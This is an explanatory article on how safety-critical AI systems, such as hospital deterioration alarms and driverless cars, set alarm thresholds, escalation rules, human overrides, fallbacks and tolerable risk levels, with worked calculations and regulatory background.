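# Setting error rates, human override and escalation rules in safety-critical AI systems

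## The four settings and the errors they trade against each other

A safety-critical system is one whose failure can injure people or seriously damage property or the environment. *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a study by the National Academies, which advise the US government on science and engineering, gives anti-lock brakes, ventilators, train protection and reactor shutdown systems as examples. The European Union's AI Act makes a similar distinction. Its 2026 amendment, whose official text appears in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), treats software as a "safety component" if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety, or if its failure would endanger people or property. The definition excludes software that only adds convenience or efficiency.

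Engineers have long designed safety-critical systems to guard against breakdowns. Machine learning adds another problem: a learned component can work exactly as designed and still be wrong. The National Academies find that these components have significant error rates, partly because sensors never capture everything and partly because the components are statistical. Better data and sensors lower these rates but don't bring them to zero. Someone therefore has to decide which errors the system will make more often, and who or what will catch them.

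Four settings make up most of that decision. The decision threshold is the estimated probability of danger above which the system acts. The escalation rule determines when a case passes from the system to a person, or from one person to another with more authority. An override is a human action that stops, reverses or replaces what the system is doing. The fallback is what the system does by default when it, its sensors or its human backup fails. For an automated car, this usually means stopping, which engineers call a minimal risk condition.

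### The settings on a hospital ward

In a hypothetical hospital, software reads each ward patient's pulse, breathing, blood pressure and laboratory results, and estimates the chance that the patient will die or need intensive care within 24 hours. The hospital has set the alarm threshold at 5%. When a man recovering from bowel surgery goes from 3% to 8%, an alarm goes to his nurse's phone. If the nurse doesn't answer within ten minutes, the escalation rule sends the alarm to the doctor on call, and then to the rapid response team, intensive-care staff who come to the bedside. Another patient's alarm sounds because her pulse is racing after a walk to the bathroom. The nurse checks her and cancels the alarm, which is an override. Calling the team to a patient the software rates as safe would also be an override. Later, the laboratory feed fails. Under the fallback, the software marks patients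 as unscored instead of showing old numbers, and the nurses go back to adding up a warning score by hand.

That last step gives up less than it seems to. *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence* (Edelson, Churpek and colleagues, 2024) compared six warning scores on 362,926 admissions to seven hospital campuses in the Yale New Haven system. The National Early Warning Score (NEWS), which a nurse can calculate by hand, did better than two of the three AI products.

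### Counting the errors

A false positive, or false alarm, is a warning of a danger that is not there. A false negative, or miss, is a real danger that the system fails to report. Sensitivity is the share of real dangers that the system catches, and specificity is the share of safe cases in which it raises no alarm. The base rate is the share of all cases in which the danger is present, and it depends more on the patients than on the software.

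A nurse who hears an alarm wants to know how likely it is to be true. Statisticians call the share of alarms that are true the positive predictive value, or precision. Calculating it from sensitivity and specificity also requires the base rate.

Suppose the software makes 10,000 assessments and 200 of them concern patients who deteriorate, a base rate of 2%. With a sensitivity of 80%, it catches 160 and misses 40. Even with a specificity of 90%, it raises false alarms in 10% of the 9,800 assessments of stable patients, or 980 in total.

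| | Patient deteriorates | Patient stays stable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 160 hits | 980 false alarms | 1,140 |
| No alarm | 40 misses | 8,820 correct silences | 8,860 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

Of the 1,140 alarms 160 are true, which is 14%, or about one in seven. In general:

share of alarms that are true = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ [sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)]

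If the base rate were 1% instead of 2%, only one alarm in 13 would be true. In a unit where a fifth of the assessments precede a deterioration, two alarms in three would be true, provided that the software's sensitivity and specificity stayed the same. With the base rate at 2% and sensitivity still at 80%, the hospital would need a specificity of 98.4% for half the alarms to be true.

An alarm that is right one time in seven is still informative. It raises the patient's estimated chance of deterioration from 2% to 14%, while an assessment without an alarm lowers it to about 0.45%. Overall accuracy is almost useless to a hospital here, because the software is right in 89.8% of assessments but would be right in 98% if it never raised an alarm.

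The 2% is realistic, though the rate depends on what one counts. In the Yale data, 4.6% of admissions included a deterioration. Figures from Edelson and colleagues imply a base rate of only about 1.1% per individual score, because even a patient who deteriorates is scored many times well before it happens. Sensitivity also depends on the unit. At one threshold, eCART, the best of the six scores, flagged 52% of the scores taken in the 24 hours before a deterioration, but 84% of the admissions in which one occurred. A vendor may therefore quote 84% for the same product that a hospital measures at 52%. The figure for admissions is higher because a patient counts as caught after crossing the threshold once, even if that happens days before the event.

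The example's 80% and 90% are also optimistic. The Epic Deterioration Index, a score built into Epic's widely used health records software, had a sensitivity of 51% per score at a specificity of 91.5%.

### Why moving the threshold exchanges one error for the other

Patients who will deteriorate tend to score higher than patients who will not, but the two groups overlap. For example, someone with chronic heart failure can score higher than someone in the first hours of an infection. Raising the alarm threshold removes some false alarms but also some true ones, and lowering it brings both back. As long as the model and its inputs stay the same, moving the threshold cannot reduce both errors at once.

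Churpek, Carey and colleagues (2025), in *Multicenter Development and Prospective Validation of eCARTv5*, measured the exchange on 1.77 million admissions to 21 US hospitals. The current version of eCART gives each patient a score from 0 to 100. With the threshold at 93, sensitivity was 51.8% and 9.0% of alarms were true. With the threshold at 97, sensitivity fell to 38.6% and the share of true alarms rose to 14.2%, about the one in seven of the worked example. (A score of 93 is plainly not a 93% probability. A hospital that wants to set its threshold as a probability has to convert the score first.)

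For every 1,000 scores that preceded a deterioration, the higher threshold misses 132 more but avoids about 2,900 false alarms, or roughly 22 for each additional miss. Preferring 97 to 93 makes sense only if one miss matters less than about 22 false alarms, and a hospital may never have written down how it weighs the two.

Engineers plot the full range of thresholds as a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, on which each threshold is one point. The vertical axis shows sensitivity, and the horizontal axis shows the share of safe cases that trigger an alarm. The curve starts at the bottom left, where the threshold is so high that nothing triggers an alarm, and ends at the top right, where everything does. For a useful model, it climbs steeply and then flattens, because lowering the threshold at first catches many patients with few extra false alarms, while catching the last few patients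 adds a great many.

When the danger is rare, a precision-recall curve is often easier to use. It plots the share of alarms that are true against sensitivity, and it generally falls from left to right. At the far right, where every patient triggers an alarm, that share equals the base rate.

Researchers and vendors often summarise a model by the area under its ROC curve, which is the probability that a randomly chosen dangerous case scores higher than a randomly chosen safe one. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model gives 1. Churpek and colleagues report 0.834 for eCARTv5. The figure is useful for comparing models, but it isn't tied to any one alarm threshold, so a ward can't use it to work out how many alarms to expect.

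A better model can reduce both errors. In the Yale comparison, at thresholds that gave eCART and the Epic index a per-score sensitivity of about one half, 17.3% of eCART's alarms were true, compared with 6.3% of the Epic index's. Counted by admission, eCART alerted on 47,710 fewer patients and caught 304 more deteriorations. Edelson and Churpek also helped to develop eCART, so an independent comparison would be useful. The owner of a better model still has to choose a threshold. At eCART's stricter threshold of 97, specificity was 98.4%, which would make half the alarms true in the worked example. Only 23.3% were true at Yale, because sensitivity was 42.5% and the base rate was lower than in the example.

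### Who fixes the settings

The developer fixes the curve by training the model. The organisation that deploys the model usually picks the point on it, often with little evidence to guide the choice. Byrd, Southwell and colleagues (2023), in *Validation of a Proprietary Deterioration Index Model and Performance in Hospitalized Adults*, noted that hundreds of hospitals had adopted the Epic index while the best score at which to act remained unclear.

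Stanford Hospital tested Epic's model on 6,232 of its own patients and chose a threshold of 65, where sensitivity and the share of alarms that were true were both 20% (Gallo, Shieh and colleagues, 2024, *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration*). Under the escalation rule the hospital wrote, an alert goes to the patient's nurse and physician together, and they meet to work through a checklist of possible causes. The rule requires no specific treatment, so the clinicians can conclude that nothing needs doing.

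A patient whose score peaks at 64.9 hardly differs from one whose score peaks at 65.1, except that the second sets off the alert. Gallo and colleagues used this to estimate the combined effect of the alert and the meeting. Among about 950 patients within seven points of the threshold, crossing it was associated with a drop of 10.4 percentage points in the combined rate of rapid response calls, transfers to intensive care and cardiac arrests. The uncertainty is wide, from 0.8 to 20.1 points, and deaths did not clearly change. There was no such drop at 65 before the hospital switched the alerts on. This is decent evidence that where a hospital sets the threshold affects the patients near it.

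Professional bodies and researchers supply some conventions. According to *A High-Precision Time-Varying Survival Model for Early Prediction of Patient Deterioration* (2026), the Royal College of Physicians recommends NEWS2, a revision of NEWS based on expert opinion, and hospitals across NHS England use it. *Development and Validation of a Machine Learning Algorithm Using Clinical Pages* (Steitz, McCoy and colleagues, 2024) found that earlier work on warning scores had aimed for 10% to 20% of alarms to be true, a range that includes one in seven.

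Regulators mostly decide what has to be in place and leave others to set the numerical targets. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (Faruq and Deoras, 2026) explains that software that detects a life-threatening condition such as sepsis and raises an alarm is a medical device under the agency's oversight. The FDA has cleared eCARTv5 based on the validation by Churpek and colleagues. Yet Edelson and colleagues complain that the agency gives so little guidance that there are no agreed thresholds or performance targets for comparing such products.

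The EU's AI Act divides the work between the developer and the deploying organisation more explicitly. Under the European Commission's *Article 15*, the developer of a high-risk system must declare its accuracy in the instructions for use, and may rely on backup or fail-safe plans to make it robust. *Article 14* requires a design that lets people disregard, override or reverse the output, and stop the system in a safe state. *Article 26* obliges the deploying organisation to assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to exercise it, and otherwise lets the organisation arrange its own staff. None of the three articles sets a maximum rate of misses or false alarms, and none is binding yet. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, gives start dates of 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex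 III and 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products.

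## Deciding how much harm is tolerable

Moving a threshold trades misses for false alarms, but a hospital or carmaker still has to decide how many of each to accept. Engineers of safety-critical systems try to decide this first. They list the ways the system could hurt someone, rate each one, and set a tolerable risk, which is the rate of harm that a regulator, company or the public accepts from a system in use. The National Academies call a system safe when its risk is below that rate. They also point out that people get hurt if the rate is set too high, and that a useful technology may never be introduced if it is set too low.

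### Listing and rating the hazards

A hazard is a situation that could lead to harm. On the hospital ward, the software could miss a patient who is getting worse. It could also call a nurse away from a sicker patient, send an alarm to a phone in a locker, or keep showing yesterday's potassium result after the laboratory feed has failed. Changing the alarm threshold affects only the first two hazards.

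*Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) describes how engineers in aviation and similar industries set safety requirements. They first describe the system's surroundings, including the people in them, and what the system has to do there. They look for hazards in the combination of the two, then write safety requirements that include acceptable failure rates. Next they check that the requirements deal with every hazard. They repeat the process as the design develops, because a safeguard can bring hazards of its own, as when a fire suppression system in an electronics bay fails. Bloomfield and Rushby trace the failures of modern aircraft to flaws in checking the requirements against the hazards, and they attribute none of the accidents to software that departed from its specification. Before the fatal Boeing 737 MAX crashes, for example, nobody had properly dealt with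 the failure of a single sensor.

Under ISO 26262, the main functional safety standard for road vehicles, engineers grade each hazard on three scales. Severity runs from no injury to likely death. Exposure is how often the vehicle is in a situation where the fault would be dangerous, and the top grade can mean more than a tenth of its driving time. Controllability is whether the driver or other people could still prevent the harm, and the worst grade means fewer than nine in ten could. The three grades together determine an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL) from A to D. A hazard with the worst grade on every scale gets a D, and one grade better on any scale lowers the level by one.

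A fault that makes the steering drift at motorway speed can kill, and many cars spend more than a tenth of their time on fast roads. If somewhat more than nine in ten drivers could correct the drift, the hazard is rated ASIL C. In a car with no driver to correct it, the same fault is rated ASIL D.

A hospital can ask the same three questions. An out-of-date potassium value is a serious hazard, but during the day a nurse at the bedside may notice that the patient looks ill. The same fault is harder to control at night, when there are fewer nurses on the ward.

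### Four rules for choosing the rate

British safety law requires companies to make risks "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. A company must keep adding safeguards until the next one would cost grossly more than the harm it would prevent. As a guide, the Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator, treats a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of death as the most that an industrial activity should impose on a member of the public, and 1 in a million as low enough to need little further work. ALARP pushes companies to keep improving, but engineers can disagree about what is practicable, and that changes when a sensor gets cheaper. Menon and Alexander (2018), in *Ethics and the safety of autonomous systems*, add that outside the nuclear industry much of the guidance requires only the total risk to be ALARP and gives little help on weighing one risk against another.

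Another rule is that the new system must be no worse than the one it replaces. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) applies this rule to driverless vehicles, defining a risk as unreasonable if the overall danger to occupants and other road users is greater than with a manually driven vehicle in a comparable service. Hospitals could use the same rule. A ward that already uses NEWS, for example, would have no safety reason to switch to either of the AI products that did worse at Yale. The rule cannot be applied where there is nothing to replace, as with a diagnostic system in a remote region with no doctors.

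A stricter rule, positive risk balance, requires the system to cause less harm in total than human drivers do on average, and that average includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones. Germany's ethics commission on automated driving used the phrase in 2017.

A fourth benchmark, the "careful and competent" human driver, is harder to meet because such a driver is none of these. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported that the first global rules for fully automated driving were adopted in June. They require a vehicle to be free of unreasonable risk and to at least match a competent human driver. They are not in force yet. The United Nations (2026) received the text of the new Regulation No. 185 on 28 July, and countries have six months from then to object.

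Nobody has defined exactly how good the careful driver is. The draft UN guidance in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* treats the careful driver as a general concept and leaves manufacturers to explain how they apply it. The January draft of the global rules also had no single pass mark, according to the law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). Instead, the manufacturer presents a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is safe enough to sell.

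Britain combines two of the rules. Lewis Silkin's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026) explains that, under the Automated Vehicles Act, the official safety principles must aim for vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent drivers, and for safer roads overall. The UK government's *Public invited to have their say on self-driving vehicle safety* (2026) describes the careful and competent driver as a higher standard than the average driver. The draft principles, due before Parliament in 2027, describe the careful driver through behaviour, such as anticipating hazards and adapting to road conditions.

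### The targets in numbers

Some industries also put figures on tolerable risk. They don't all count the same thing.

| Source of target | What it counts | Rate per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Certification of large aircraft | Each type of failure that could destroy the aircraft | below 10⁻⁹ |
| IEC 61508, level 4 | Dangerous failures of one safety function | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |
| IEC 61508, level 3 | The same | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
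| IEC 61508, level 2 | The same | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| IEC 61508, level 1 | The same | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | Deaths, for the whole automated driving system | 10⁻⁷, as an indication |

The aviation figure of one in a billion flight hours comes from dividing a larger allowance. Past records showed about one serious accident per million hours, and aircraft systems caused about a tenth of them. Regulators therefore allowed one system-caused accident per 10 million hours. They assumed that an aircraft has about 100 possible catastrophic failures and gave each an equal share. Bloomfield and Rushby also describe the target in words, saying that engineers should not expect a given failure in the entire lifetime of all aircraft of one type. In addition, no single fault, however unlikely, may cause a catastrophe.

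IEC 61508, a general standard for electronic safety systems, defines four safety integrity levels (SILs). The National Academies suggest that traffic lights could need SIL 1 and electronic flight controls SIL 4, although aviation has its own scheme. The rates in the table apply to functions in frequent or continuous use. For a function that a plant needs no more than once a year, such as an emergency shutdown, the standard limits the chance of failure each time it is needed to below one in 10 at SIL 1 and below one in 10,000 at SIL 4.

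The automotive safety integrity levels (ASILs) of ISO 26262 set how rigorously a company must design, check and test a component, rather than how often it may fail. Hardware wears out at a rate that engineers can estimate, so the standard gives figures for random hardware failures, such as fewer than one per 100 million hours for ASIL D. A software bug is present from the start and appears whenever the right conditions arise, so the standard relies on careful development to keep bugs out. ISO 26262 covers only malfunctions, so a neural network that overlooks a pedestrian while every part works as designed falls under ISO 21448 instead. A company therefore can't derive a tolerable miss rate from an ASIL.

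The EU figure is the only one in the table that is expressed in deaths, but it has little legal force. The European Commission put it in a footnote, as a number that manufacturers "could" consider, and allows other measures if they show that the risk is not unreasonable. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), which amends the earlier regulation, leaves the footnote unchanged.

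### Spending the allowance

Suppose a company runs 3,000 driverless taxis for 10 hours a day and adopts the EU figure of one death per 10 million hours.

3,000 vehicles × 10 hours × 365 days = 10.95 million hours a year

10.95 million ÷ 10 million = about 1.1 deaths a year

With 20,000 vehicles, the fleet drives 73 million hours a year, and the same target allows about 7.3 deaths. An hour's ride is equally dangerous in both fleets, but the public would hear of a death about once a year with the smaller fleet and every seven weeks with the larger one. Bloomfield and Rushby warn that minor risks can become intolerable when a technology repeats them on a vast scale. To keep deaths at 1.1 a year as the fleet grew, the company would have to reduce the rate to one per 67 million hours.

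These figures are averages. If deaths occur independently, a fleet of 3,000 that exactly meets the target has a one-in-three chance of no deaths in a year and about a one-in-ten chance of three or more. A single good or bad year is therefore weak evidence of whether the company has met its target.

The company next divides the allowance among perception, which detects and identifies what is around the car, planning, which decides how to drive, and the fallback. The shares here are invented:

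| Part | Share | Deaths per hour | Deaths a year, 3,000 vehicles | Deaths a year, 20,000 vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | 40% | 4 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.44 | 2.9 |
| Planning | 30% | 3 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.33 | 2.2 |
| Fallback | 10% | 1 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.11 | 0.7 |
| Reserve | 20% | 2 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.22 | 1.5 |
| Total | 100% | 10 × 10⁻⁸ | 1.10 | 7.3 |

The reserve covers everything else, including hazards that nobody has listed. A faulty update sent to every car at once would use up some of it. If the company finds more such hazards than it expected, it has to reduce the amount of harm it allows from the AI components.

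An engineer can't test a camera against "4 × 10⁻⁸ deaths per hour", so they must convert that share into a rate of misses per encounter. Suppose that once in every 1,000 hours a person is in the car's path and will die if perception misses them. Perception may then miss one person in 25,000 such encounters. The same calculation applies to the fallback. If the car needs it once per 1,000 hours, one use in 100,000 may end in a death.

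A second sensor helps less when the same conditions, such as heavy rain, can blind both. If a camera and a lidar (a laser scanner) each miss one person in 200 and their misses are unrelated, both should miss the same person only once in 40,000 encounters, which meets the perception target of one in 25,000. But if the lidar also fails in one of every ten cases where the camera does, the pair misses one person in 2,000, which is 12.5 times the allowed rate. Bloomfield and Rushby caution against assuming independence even when separate teams have built the two components. They write that diversity almost certainly helps, but that it is very hard to calculate by how much.

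### Is better than the average driver good enough?

The American robotaxi company Waymo publishes a running comparison of its cars with average human drivers. By the end of June 2026, the cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver. Waymo reports 95% fewer crashes involving serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, and 82% fewer crashes with any injury. Its figures imply about 3 serious crashes, compared with 58 expected for human drivers, and about 183 injury crashes, compared with 1,024.

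The human benchmark comes from police records and traffic counts in the places where Waymo operates. The company leaves out freeways and gives more weight to the neighbourhoods its cars use most. For crashes with any injury, it also adds an estimate of those not reported to the police. It can't adjust for time of day, because the mileage data are yearly averages. According to Quartz (2026), analysts saw another limit in the company's earlier data, because the cars drive only on urban roads that the company has mapped in advance. Waymo made the comparison itself, but it used crash reports required by the US government and peer-reviewed methods, and outsiders can download the data.

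This is strong evidence of a positive risk balance on those roads. Comparing Waymo with a careful and competent driver is harder, because nobody records how many miles people drive while sober and attentive. A rough check is still possible. If such drivers had only a quarter of the average rate of serious crashes, they would have had 14 or 15 over this distance. Waymo had 3, which is few enough for luck to matter, but even the upper end of the 95% confidence interval is about 9. Waymo argues that its cars are "safe enough" in a safety case before releasing the software, and does not treat the comparison with human drivers as proof.

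*Ethics, Safety, and Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman, Kuipers and colleagues, 2021) is a published discussion of when autonomous vehicles should be allowed on the road. Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, had earlier said they needed to be 10 to 100 times safer than human drivers. He argued that the public sees the people a machine kills but never those it saves, and that real roads tend to be harder than the tests. The standard also rises over time, because automatic emergency braking keeps making human drivers safer.

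Harm can also shift from one group to another even as the average improves. In a hypothetical city, human drivers kill 100 people a year: 60 in vehicles, 38 on foot and 2 in wheelchairs. After driverless cars replace them, deaths fall to 50 a year: 25 in vehicles, 19 on foot and 6 in wheelchairs. The total has halved, but three times as many wheelchair users die. Menon and Alexander hold that a company has to justify such a transfer explicitly even when the total falls. RoSPA, a British accident prevention charity, warned the UK government that aggregate comparisons with human drivers can mask important differences.

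Automated driving can shift harm onto people whom the vision system detects poorly. Koopman's team found that a widely used vision system failed to detect people in yellow raincoats and high-visibility vests, sometimes through long stretches of video. Koopman expects similar trouble with wheelchair users, who seldom appear in training data. Waymo's figures show no such shift between large groups, with injury crashes down 93% for pedestrians, 86% for cyclists and 82% for motorcyclists. But these categories are too broad to show whether harm has shifted to wheelchair users or to road workers in yellow vests.

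Koopman has also argued, with the legal scholar William Widen, that a computer driver should owe other people the same duty of care as a human one. A driver who runs a red light and kills someone can't use twenty years of careful driving as a defence. On this view, a company should be held responsible for a negligent manoeuvre however good its fleet's record is. The EU regulation already contains some duties of this kind, requiring the car to obey traffic rules and not to put its passengers' lives above those of people outside.

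The counterargument is that delay also leads to deaths. Suppose human drivers, covering the same 73 million hours as the fleet of 20,000, would cause 14.6 deaths a year instead of 7.3. Each year of delay would then mean 7.3 more deaths, and nobody would know which people the fleet would have saved. In Waymo's case, the benchmark implies that keeping the cars off the road until now would have led to 841 more injury crashes if people had driven the same miles themselves. The difference would be smaller if they had taken the bus or stayed at home.

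The reply is weaker when the system is not yet safer. Widen calls the argument for releasing it anyway a "losses now, gains later" justification, and compares such a release to using people on the highways as guinea pigs. Menon and Alexander allow a company to accept extra risk now for fewer deaths later, but only if it demonstrates the later gain and uses the argument just to adjust a plan justified on other grounds.

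In the imaginary city, the two sides do conflict. Holding the cars back for a year to fix the wheelchair problem would save 4 wheelchair users but lead to 54 more deaths among other people. That is a strong case for releasing the cars, but doing so would put wheelchair users at greater risk to make everyone else safer. The company could reduce that risk by keeping the cars slow, or away from hospitals and care homes, until it has fixed the detector.

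## Calculating the threshold at which the system acts

To decide when an alarm should sound for a particular patient, a hospital has to compare the harm that sounding it might cause with the harm that not sounding it might cause, given how likely the patient is to deteriorate. A tolerable rate of harm isn't enough to make this decision because it only limits the total number of injuries.

### From costs to a threshold

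Let p be the probability that a patient will deteriorate, C_FP the harm from a false alarm and C_FN the harm from a miss. Harm of any kind counts, including pain, lost time and death.

If the alarm sounds, it is false with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C_FP. If it stays silent, the expected cost is p × C_FN. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, set out the general rule of choosing the option with the lower expected cost. On that rule the alarm should sound when

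(1 − p) × C_FP < p × C_FN

Adding p × C_FP to both sides gives C_FP < p × (C_FP + C_FN), and therefore

p > C_FP ÷ (C_FP + C_FN)

The threshold depends only on how bad a miss is relative to a false alarm. If a miss is as bad as 19 false alarms, the threshold is 1 ÷ (1 + 19), or 5%, which is the setting in the hypothetical hospital. When the man recovering from bowel surgery was at 3%, the expected harm of sounding the alarm was equal to 0.97 false alarms, and that of staying silent was only 0.57. At 8%, the expected harm is 0.92 with an alarm and 1.52 without one, so the alarm should sound.

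Both costs measure the extra harm of an error compared with the correct decision. Some patients get worse however quickly the team arrives, so C_FN is only the extra harm of missing a deterioration compared with catching it. The threshold therefore depends on how well the response works. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) gives the example of a drug that cuts the risk of a heart attack by a tenth but causes an equally serious side effect in 1% of patients. The drug is worth giving only to patients whose risk is above 10%, because at 10% it lowers the risk by one percentage point, which the side effect cancels out. If it cut the risk by a fifth, the threshold would be 5%.

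### Reading a threshold backwards

The formula also works in reverse. A threshold t implies that one miss is as bad as (1 − t) ÷ t false alarms.

| Threshold | False alarms as bad as one miss |
|---|---|
| 2% | 49 |
| 5% | 19 |
| 10% | 9 |
| 20% | 4 |
| 50% | 1 |

A hospital that sets its threshold at 20% treats a miss as only four times as bad as a false alarm, even if no one there chose that ratio. A patient's threshold also implies a ratio. *Extensions to decision curve analysis, a novel method for evaluating diagnostic tests* gives the example of a man who would have a prostate biopsy only if his risk of cancer were at least 20%, which means he considers a missed cancer four times as harmful as an unnecessary biopsy.

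Data scientists often pick the threshold that gives the best result on a standard performance measure, and their choice of measure determines how many false alarms count as equal to one miss. Maximising accuracy leads to a threshold of 50%, which treats a miss and a false alarm as equally bad. F1, another common measure, combines sensitivity with the share of alarms that are true. Muric and Minton (2026), in *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems*, note that the threshold that maximises F1 is always half of the F1 it achieves. If the best F1 on the ward were 0.4, the threshold would be 20%. A third measure, the Youden index, adds sensitivity and specificity. According to Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, maximising it amounts to using the base rate as the threshold,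 which is 2% on the ward. With the same software and patients, the hospital would treat a miss as equal to 1, 4 or 49 false alarms, depending on the measure.

### Comparing two settings

A hospital can also compare settings by counting errors, which works even when the score isn't a probability. Setting A is from the earlier example of 10,000 assessments, and setting B has a higher threshold.

| | Sensitivity | Specificity | Misses | False alarms |
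|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setting A | 80% | 90% | 40 | 980 |
| Setting B | 60% | 97% | 80 | 294 |

Setting A avoids 40 misses but causes 686 more false alarms, or about 17 for each miss avoided. It is better only if one miss is worse than about 17 false alarms.

If a miss is as bad as 19 false alarms, A's errors are equivalent to 40 × 19 + 980 = 1,740 false alarms and B's to 1,814, so A is slightly better. At a ratio of 10, B is better, with a total of 1,094 against A's 1,380. At a ratio of 4, B's total is 614 and A's is 1,140. Switching the alarm off would give a total of 800, so a hospital that valued a miss at four false alarms would do better with no alarm than with setting A.

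This agrees with the formula, which gives a threshold of 5.5% for a ratio of 17. Setting A raises an alarm in 726 assessments where B doesn't, and the patient deteriorates in 40 of them, or 5.5%.

### When people weigh the errors differently

Doctors and patients may not agree on a single ratio. Van Calster and colleagues give the example of ADNEX, a model that estimates the chance that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Surgeons use the estimate to help choose between advanced and conservative surgery. When researchers asked clinicians in several countries what threshold was reasonable, the answers ranged from 5% to 40%. A surgeon who uses a 5% threshold accepts up to 19 unnecessary operations for each cancer treated, compared with up to 1.5 at a 40% threshold.

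Decision-curve analysis deals with this by comparing the options at every threshold in the reasonable range. At each one it calculates the net benefit:

net benefit = (true alarms ÷ n) − (false alarms ÷ n) × t ÷ (1 − t)

Here n is the number of cases and t is the threshold. The last term converts false alarms into an equivalent number of true ones. At a threshold of 5%, 19 false alarms cancel out one true alarm, so setting A's 980 false alarms cancel out about 52 of its 160 true ones. That leaves a net benefit of 108 true alarms per 10,000 assessments, compared with about 105 for setting B. At 20%, A falls to minus 85 and B to about 46, while never raising an alarm has a net benefit of zero at any threshold.

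In a test on 894 women, ADNEX with a threshold of 10% flagged 414 of the 434 cancers and 164 of the 460 benign tumours. Its net benefit was 0.44, compared with about 0.43 for giving every woman advanced surgery. The difference looks small because net benefit is measured in cancers treated. Using the model would spare 296 women with benign tumours advanced surgery but miss 20 cancers. A 10% threshold counts each missed cancer as equal to nine unnecessary operations, so the 20 misses offset 180 of the operations avoided. The net gain is equivalent to avoiding 116 unnecessary operations, or 13 for every 100 women.

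Vickers and colleagues recommend a model if it has the highest net benefit across the whole range of reasonable thresholds, as ADNEX did compared with operating on everyone or no one. If one option is better in part of the range and another is better elsewhere, as with settings A and B, people have to settle their disagreement about the relative harm of missed cases and false alarms before they can choose. Net benefit leaves out the effort of running the model unless the analyst subtracts it.

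### Capping one error

Sometimes a regulator or a company has already fixed the highest acceptable rate of one type of error. The driverless taxi company in the previous section, for example, could let its perception system miss at most one person in 25,000 encounters. Neyman-Pearson classification suits this situation because it caps the rate of one type of error and makes the rate of the other as low as possible.

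The obvious method, choosing the threshold that just meets the cap on past data, is unreliable. In *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, Tong, Feng and Li (2016) tested it on 1,000 simulated data sets with a cap of 5%. About half of the resulting classifiers had a true error rate above 5%, because the error rate measured on a sample is as likely to be below the true rate as above it.

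Their solution is to leave a safety margin, calculated from the number of past cases. To be 95% confident that a system misses at most 5% of dangers, a company needs at least 59 dangerous cases that it did not use to train the model, and the system has to catch all of them. A system that missed more than 5% of dangers would have less than a 5% chance of catching them all. For the cap of one in 25,000, the same calculation requires about 74,900 encounters without a miss.

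A cap on one error rate places no limit on the other. In *Neyman-Pearson Classification with Indecisions*, Rava and Gang (2026) capped one error at 25% on data from COMPAS, a score that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, and the other error came out well above 25%. They propose capping both errors and leaving uncertain cases undecided, for example for a person to assess. Van Calster and colleagues object to fixed minimum sensitivities in medicine altogether. Requiring a model to find at least 90% of cancers, for example, can lead to very different thresholds depending on the base rate and the model's specificity, and so to very different numbers of unnecessary operations.

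Conformal risk control, introduced by Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, also sets a limit, and it can handle harms that come in degrees, such as the share of a tumour that software fails to outline. The user sets aside n past cases that the model has not been trained on and measures the loss in each one at different thresholds. The user then picks the least cautious threshold for which

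(total loss in the n cases + B) ÷ (n + 1) ≤ the target

B is the largest possible loss in a single case. Adding it allows for the chance that the next case has that loss.

Suppose the hospital wants to miss at most 20% of deteriorations and has records of 200, each from a different patient. A miss counts as a loss of 1, so B is 1. The three methods allow different numbers of misses in those records:

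| Method | Most misses allowed among 200 |
|---|---|
| Meet the cap on past data | 40 |
| Conformal risk control | 39 |
| Neyman-Pearson with 95% confidence | 30 |

Setting A, with 40 misses, passes only the first test. Conformal risk control is less strict than Neyman-Pearson because it keeps the miss rate below 20% only on average, over many hypothetical hospitals that each calibrate the software on their own patients. An individual hospital can exceed 20%. Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the method on images of gut polyps, aiming to miss no more than 10% of each polyp on average. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the miss rate averaged 9.87% with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points, so many splits must have exceeded 10%. The Neyman-Pearson margin is the better choice for a safety limit that each hospital has to meet.

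The conformal guarantee assumes that new cases come from the same mix as past ones, which stops being true if the hospital opens a transplant unit. It also assumes that the loss never increases as the system becomes more cautious. This holds for misses, because lowering the threshold can't create one, but the share of alarms that are false can rise or fall as the threshold drops. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that the method can fail almost completely when the loss behaves this way. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) extends the guarantee to some of these cases, provided that the chosen threshold doesn't depend too much on a few data points.

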